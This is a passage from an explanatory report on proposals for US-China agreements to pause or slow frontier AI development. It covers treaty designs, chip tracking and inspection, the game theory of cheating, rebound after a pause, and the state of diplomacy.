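The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek's V3 took. Training runs between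 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, and it might last for decades.

The MIRI researchers do not expect governments to sign this agreement soon, so they outline steps towards it. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify compliance only after these steps.

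Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would allow more development. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, the countries take joint control of AI chips, then let companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those models for safety research until around 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

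A much lighter scheme would set a minimum interval between each company's frontier releases. In the LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, companies would first delay their next release by two weeks. The minimum interval would then grow by two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Outsiders could check most of this from public release dates. This scheme would be the easiest to verify, but it would also slow development the least because it limits only releases.

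### Counting chips

The stricter designs rely on chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes, computing power is physical, measurable and concentrated in a few companies.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Each country would list the location, type and serial numbers of these chips, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would count the chips and compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records.

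In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Checking a chip's location remotely needs more development. The chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

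A count of chips would mainly miss those that have already disappeared from the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

Plan A estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If China has the equivalent of two million H100s, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, the untraced 1.5% would be equivalent to 30,000 H100s. In the example given earlier, about that many could complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, and Plan A calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The project would take less time than estimated if it obtained much better methods from elsewhere.

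### Finding undeclared data centres

An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size from its buildings, power lines and heat. They are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Agencies already have the satellites for this. Inspectors could also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to confirm that they were not data centres.

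Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret sites, partly because newer training methods could let many small data centres train a model together.

Inspectors would also need access to suspicious buildings. MIRI's draft would require a country to admit them within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the consent of every member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

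### How small a cluster could break the limit?

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, using low-precision arithmetic at half its top speed. At that rate, a thousand H100s would do 10^24 operations in just under 12 days.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 operations | Chance of finding the site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Very good |
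| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | Poor |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | Very poor |

With the slower speed used in the earlier example, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, each run would take 2.5 times as long.

The smallest cluster that inspectors could hope to find from outside probably has between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two weeks, and one of 100 could do so in four months. Enforcing that limit would therefore require good sales records and informants as well as satellites. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would be easier to enforce, since 100 chips would need three years to reach it.

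MIRI's timetable for registering chips starts with the largest clusters. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters would take until the second year, although the draft treaty itself allows only 120 days for all clusters.

### Monitoring what declared chips do

Because companies could still run existing models, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it, while chips that serve customers mostly send short pieces of text. As an invented example, suppose one update to a large model is a terabyte and each connection carries 10 megabytes a second. The update would take about 28 hours to send, but a 10-kilobyte answer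 would take a thousandth of a second.

Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. It would become less reliable as researchers found ways to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise, because much of it consists of generating text.

Inspectors could also ask data centres to log every job, and could then rerun a random sample themselves. If 300 entries in the log were false and inspectors reran 1% of all entries, the chance of missing every false one would be about 5% (0.99^300). The hard part is building a computer for the reruns that both countries trust not to leak secrets.

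Another option is to attach a secure processor to each chip that records or restricts what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

Most of these methods are not ready. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. Friedman is more sceptical in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, pointing out that the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. In the meantime, MIRI's draft would station inspectors in data centres and switch off any chips they could not check. Governments could do that today, but it might interrupt services that many businesses depend on.

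MIRI's researchers also assumed that inspectors could mostly ignore what existing models were doing. In August 2025 they judged that these models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. Under an agreement signed now, inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring use much harder than monitoring training.

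### Overseeing chip factories

Inspectors at chip factories would make sure that new chips went to declared sites. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each chip from production of the processor and its memory through packaging to installation. AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which makes them easy to tell from phone chips.

Members could usually sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. The United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, since a country could keep using the machines for years after leaving the agreement. The council could also limit how many chips the world produced each year.

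Monitoring chip factories would not require new technology, and American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile factory in a similar way under the INF Treaty. Monitoring would miss chips made before it began, and it would have to cover China's growing domestic industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but might not be able to sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

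### Protecting whistleblowers

A secret project needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might report it. MIRI's draft would protect these people and their families from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from speaking. Members would have to offer them asylum.

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on another country, even when the hidden cluster has only 16 chips. Governments could set up reporting channels now, although many would need new laws to protect whistleblowers. A repressive government could undermine this by choosing its staff carefully and stopping them from leaving. The draft includes no payment for information, because other governments might see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

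### Restricting research

A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. An idea leaves no physical trace, and a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop it.

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited categories. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. For training runs large enough to need approval, inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

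To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could probably keep track of that many people, but about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million. Monitoring researchers would also reveal less if AI models did most of the research.

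The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person does not work for the government. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. As with fission research, a ban on publication would also slow followers more than leaders.

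Under Plan A, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though they would keep the weights private. Governments could then see what the companies were working on and agree to ban a method that worried them. This would make declared research much easier to check, but a secret project could also use the published methods.

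### When less compute is enough

Without limits on research, a treaty based on chips would gradually stop working, because better algorithms would reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose such a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. At MIRI's assumed speed, 10,000 H100s could train it in four months, and intelligence agencies could probably find those chips. MIRI's researchers use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while the newer estimate given earlier is a sixfold increase.

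| H100s needed to train the model in four months | With threefold growth | With sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Now | Now |
| 1,000 | After 2.1 years | After 1.3 years |
| 100 | After 4.2 years | After 2.6 years |
| 16 | After 5.9 years | After 3.6 years |

The council could lower the limit as this happened, and in an emergency the treaty's technical director could lower it immediately for 30 days. But inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumers' computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

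Restrictions on research could help even if some people evaded them. If the restrictions slowed efficiency growth from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, 16 chips would be enough in about 12 years instead of six. Sudden breakthroughs would still be a problem. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

### Objections to these powers

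MIRI's researchers admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and control computing. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This argument will mostly persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon. The researchers also suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight.

Inspections could also expose military and commercial secrets. MIRI's draft would use more automated monitoring, send fewer foreign visitors to sensitive sites, and require inspectors to report only relevant information. But its technical body would have to share everything it learned with both the United States and China, which weakens the protection for everyone else. Friedman argues that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and each other's original declarations.

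Treaty members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly would deter violations and let the treaty limit the use of force, for example by banning the annexation of territory.

Plan A would instead make each country's computing power easy to destroy. China would build new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other country could easily attack them. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that either country could then cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI. It also objects that the plan has no decision-making procedures. Larsen concedes part of the risk and argues that building many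 more data centres under the deal makes sense only if both the verification and the threat of destruction are reliable.

Both designs would also give the United States and China most of the power. MIRI's researchers defend this by arguing that the two countries already lead in AI, that a small council can act faster, and that other countries could join it later. Plan A offers other countries access to AI models and a share of the wealth, but little say.

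### How an agreement would end

Most proposed limits on AI development are meant to end eventually, but the proposals seldom explain how. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment. None listed conditions that would show a treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set out how a country could leave early.

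A fixed end date for a limit on AI development is easy to verify, but companies could prepare for it and advance quickly once the limit ends. Governments could instead lift the limit after a period without serious AI incidents. However, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident deliberately, and a good record under the limit would not show that development would be safe without it. Progress in safety research is a more relevant condition, but countries might disagree about how much is enough.

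Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the compute limit. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the countries could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This would give considerable power to a country that wanted to resume development, since it could reject both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of members might be enough. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a disagreement would keep the limits in place, because the draft has no end date and relaxing its limits requires both the United States and China to agree.

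The two proposals also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, during which the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country that left in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would each install switches that could permanently shut down the other's data centres.

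## Whether rival countries would keep a pause

An agreement to pause AI development would last only if each government expected to do better by keeping it than by racing. Each would also need enough time to respond if the other cheated.

### Slowing down alone

The most common objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would continue and take the lead. Even Amodei, who wants a slower pace, rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei has not shown that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous, because military power also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If Bauschard is right, slowing down would be less risky for a government than Amodei's argument implies.

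The American lead is short. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, and the AI Futures Project uses a range of four to eight months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, which is longer than either. Epoch AI compares models that outsiders can test, so the true lead could be longer if American companies are holding back much stronger ones.

A developer that is ahead can use its advantage to slow down without falling behind, which Joe Carlsmith calls "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing only for himself, points out that this gains only as much time as the lead provides, which may be little if everyone has been racing.

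A leader might gain more time than that because followers depend on the leader's work. They copy its published methods, hire people who know them and train on its models' answers, a flow of knowledge called diffusion. If the leader stops, followers soon have nothing new to copy and slow down too.

### How fast a follower catches up

Gan turns this argument into an equation:

follower's pace = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

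Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month. The follower then initially gains 16.7 points a month. If the leader had been advancing at that rate, its lead was six months.

Once the leader halts, diffusion adds less each month. When the gap has shrunk to 50 points, the follower gains only about 10 points a month, and near the end it relies almost entirely on its own research. It catches up after 12 months, twice the original lead.

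The 12-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much the follower must depend on diffusion for both to be true. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share for China.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's example, it could do this with less than 1% of its compute. But its lead would shrink, leaving it less time to react if the follower sped up.

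The choice of limit also matters when the follower keeps racing. Gan's baseline is an 80% chance of a worldwide catastrophe if both countries race. If only the leader adopts a limit, a ceiling on monthly risk raises this chance to 97%, and making researchers use older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly when AI is already very capable, which lets the follower reach the same dangerous level. Fixing research at 5% of compute and safety work at 25% spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the chance to 41%. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with fixed compute shares is 86%.

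### The response window

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But unless they also stop adding chips, the later a secret project starts, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to catch up. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start of the pause would need 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

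The response window is the time a country has to react after a rival secretly breaks the limit, before the breach becomes decisive. In Gan's model, the leader's window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart development. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

In this model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep the window constant. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a limit on chip production. Such a limit might help preserve the agreement as well as slow development.

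### Paying for enough monitoring

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for the monitoring they need. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one country before monitoring costs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The countries split control equally unless one gets ahead by racing alone, in which case it gets all the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, while racing in secret as the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2, to the country that races.

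Without monitoring, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. With monitoring, a country that cheats might be caught in time, in which case its rival would restart and both would get 1.0. If the chance of this is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. When *q* is about 32%, this equals 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection. With a 12-month window, monitoring that would take an average of 31 months to find a secret project is just enough to deter cheating. With a six-month window, it would have to find the project twice as fast. But with only this minimum monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success.

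Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, enough monitoring costs 0.86 at the start and 1.5 once the response window has shrunk to 6.89 months. The window reaches that length in month 18.9 of a proposed 36-month pause, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

| Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable response window | How long cooperation can last |
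|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.45 months | Until month 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | Until month 18.9 |
| Double the baseline | 13.79 months | It cannot start |

After month 31.8, the pause would end before a secret project could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. All three results assume the leader can restart instantly. If restarting took two months, the baseline would fall from 18.9 months to 10.9.

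### What drives these results

Gan calls the results illustrative and says that the values for survival and control aren't based on evidence. The results show how the parts of an agreement affect one another, but they don't predict how long a real treaty would last. In Gan's tests, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute had the largest effects on when cooperation ended. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would last until month 10.9.

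The baseline may understate China's research capacity. It assumes that, without diffusion, the follower would advance at 13% of the leader's pace. China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so with equally good researchers China's own pace would be about 38% of the American one. In Gan's results, cooperation ends at month 8.0 if the follower's pace is 27% of the leader's and at month 2.5 if it is 42%. With a more realistic pace for China, cooperation might therefore last only a few months at the baseline cost.

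A more basic assumption is that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But if the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6, because it has far more compute. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the cheating would not succeed.

Fear of catastrophe can also weaken deterrence. If a race carried the 80% risk in Gan's wider scenario, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even if it discovered a violation. The follower would know this and could cheat without prompting the leader to restart. Once six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous, the threat to restart would become believable, and cooperation could last from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

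Gan also finds that the agreement would last longer if it required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, because the joint pause would be safer and therefore more valuable to both. In the example, cooperation would then last until month 25.5.

Even when a joint pause is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to race gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing, so it has no reason to stop first. Monitoring can make a joint pause stable but cannot ensure that both governments choose it.

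### Would each side really want to cheat?

Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be better than this. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may not be worth the extra power. This is the assurance game described earlier, also called a stag hunt.

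Gan's numbers lead to the same situation if racing alone is dangerous enough. If the chance of catastrophe when one country races were above 34% instead of 20%, racing secretly while the other paused would be worth less than 2.5, and neither country would want to cheat if the other complied. Both countries racing would still be an equilibrium, but each would mainly need reassurance that the other would comply.

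A pause between rival countries works only if both governments believe frontier AI is dangerous. Carlsmith notes that a government that doesn't may race whatever the other does, and may not even want an agreement. He also warns against assuming the other side will defect, because in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, that expectation can cause the race.

### Rebound

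AI development could rebound after a pause, as nuclear testing did after the 1958 moratorium, if companies used all their accumulated chips and ideas at once.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what could follow a pause. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been anyway, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays everything by a year. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the two. A leader that paused would recover its lead under the first model, but would have used it up under the second.

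Gan's equation for progress gives an intermediate result because it includes stored compute but not stored ideas. The table shows this result for the 18 months of full-speed progress from the earlier research cap example. Development pauses at the start while compute keeps doubling every six months.

| Length of pause | Time needed afterwards | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
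| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A three-year pause would therefore cause a total delay of less than two years and then compress 18 months of progress into less than four months. AI Impacts considers rapid progress especially bad near dangerous levels of capability, because time for safety research is most valuable then. Companies would still have the safety research they did during the pause.

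One way to judge between the two models is to ask how good a system of GPT-4's size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been almost as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and companies with a stockpile of chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, methods and experience matter more. Another test is whether a developer could jump to a much larger training run without practising on intermediate ones. AI Impacts doubts that history offers a close comparison.

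Algorithmic efficiency has grown rapidly, which suggests that the 2018 model would have been much worse. How far development rebounded after a pause would then depend heavily on whether research continued during it. Anthropic's postponed training run, whose estimated delay was only days, is an extreme case. A pause that also stopped research would leave fewer ideas to use later. It might reduce the revenue, investment and AI assistance that normally speed up development, so a full catch-up would be less likely.

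Rebound also depends on how the pause ends. A government might repeal it suddenly after a rival's breakthrough, or a court might strike it down. AI Impacts recommends raising a compute ceiling gradually instead of removing it, which would reduce the rebound, though developers could still store up ideas between steps.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety but have not agreed to limit development. Dialogue channels were announced during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes their promise as uncertain. In July, officials were planning talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that one consultant expected the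 two sides to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model."

The most concrete result came from the leaders' summit in Washington in September, where both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). They also agreed to improve communication between their armed forces during crises. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

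An incident hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show whether the other was secretly training a stronger model. Even the first stage of MIRI's plan, a joint declaration and chip tracking, would involve much more than a hotline.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo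 Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they also agreed to establish minimum safety guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Chinese leaders sound more favourable to international safety rules than Trump does, but supporting human control of AI does not commit China to slowing development. China may also have strategic reasons to favour cooperation, since it is behind and wants access to better chips. The US tightened its controls on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) names those controls among the main threats to the improvement in relations.

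Each side also suspects the other's motives. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, citing China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). If he means it, he has little reason to accept a limit that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

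### Pause first or negotiate first?

Amodei would keep export controls on China while slowing development at home and seeking an agreement with the Chinese government. He has welcomed the incident hotline. Export controls could limit China's research, giving the United States more time to respond to cheating, but they could also make China less willing to sign an agreement. In Gan's model, if the leader expects 55% of control after a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

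The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause before negotiating with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to halt capabilities research as soon as possible and then negotiate. The halt is meant to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

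This would be a strong signal, and signals matter most in a stag hunt. But the United States would have only about 12 months before China caught up, even by the project's own estimate. Negotiators took almost five years to get from the 1958 pause in nuclear testing to the Partial Test Ban Treaty. China would also gain by delaying the talks, because the American lead would shrink every month.

Some people think no voluntary deal with China would hold. They can point to the Soviet Union, which ran a vast biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty that banned such weapons. AI research may be even easier to hide. Carlsmith accepts much of this argument. He writes that even if the United States could watch every large data centre in China, it could hardly rule out a secret state project on better algorithms. Each government might then continue its own research because it expected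 the other to do so.

He adds that inspections could cause a problem even if both sides were honest. An international body would need to examine a company's methods before letting it build a stronger model. The United States would expect any Chinese staff at that body to pass the methods home, where a secret project could use them. A complete halt would avoid this, but governments would find it harder to accept because it offers no way to resume.

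Carlsmith describes several alternatives that depend less on trust. In 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies first gain a clear advantage in AI, then use it to persuade other countries to join them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested offering China a deal once the United States was certain to win. Both plans require racing first, which leaves less time for safety research. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage might restrain both countries, but Carlsmith considers this dangerously unstable. He also worries that a country strong enough to impose a limit on everyone else could abuse its power.

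He concludes that a large group of countries could probably enforce a compute-based limit for at least a few years, though he doubts it would last for decades. This may now be too optimistic, because he used an older estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the paused frontier in about 27 months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it would take about 15 months. A pause would probably slow the search for better methods, but it would still be hard to sustain for a few years unless governments kept lowering the compute limit.
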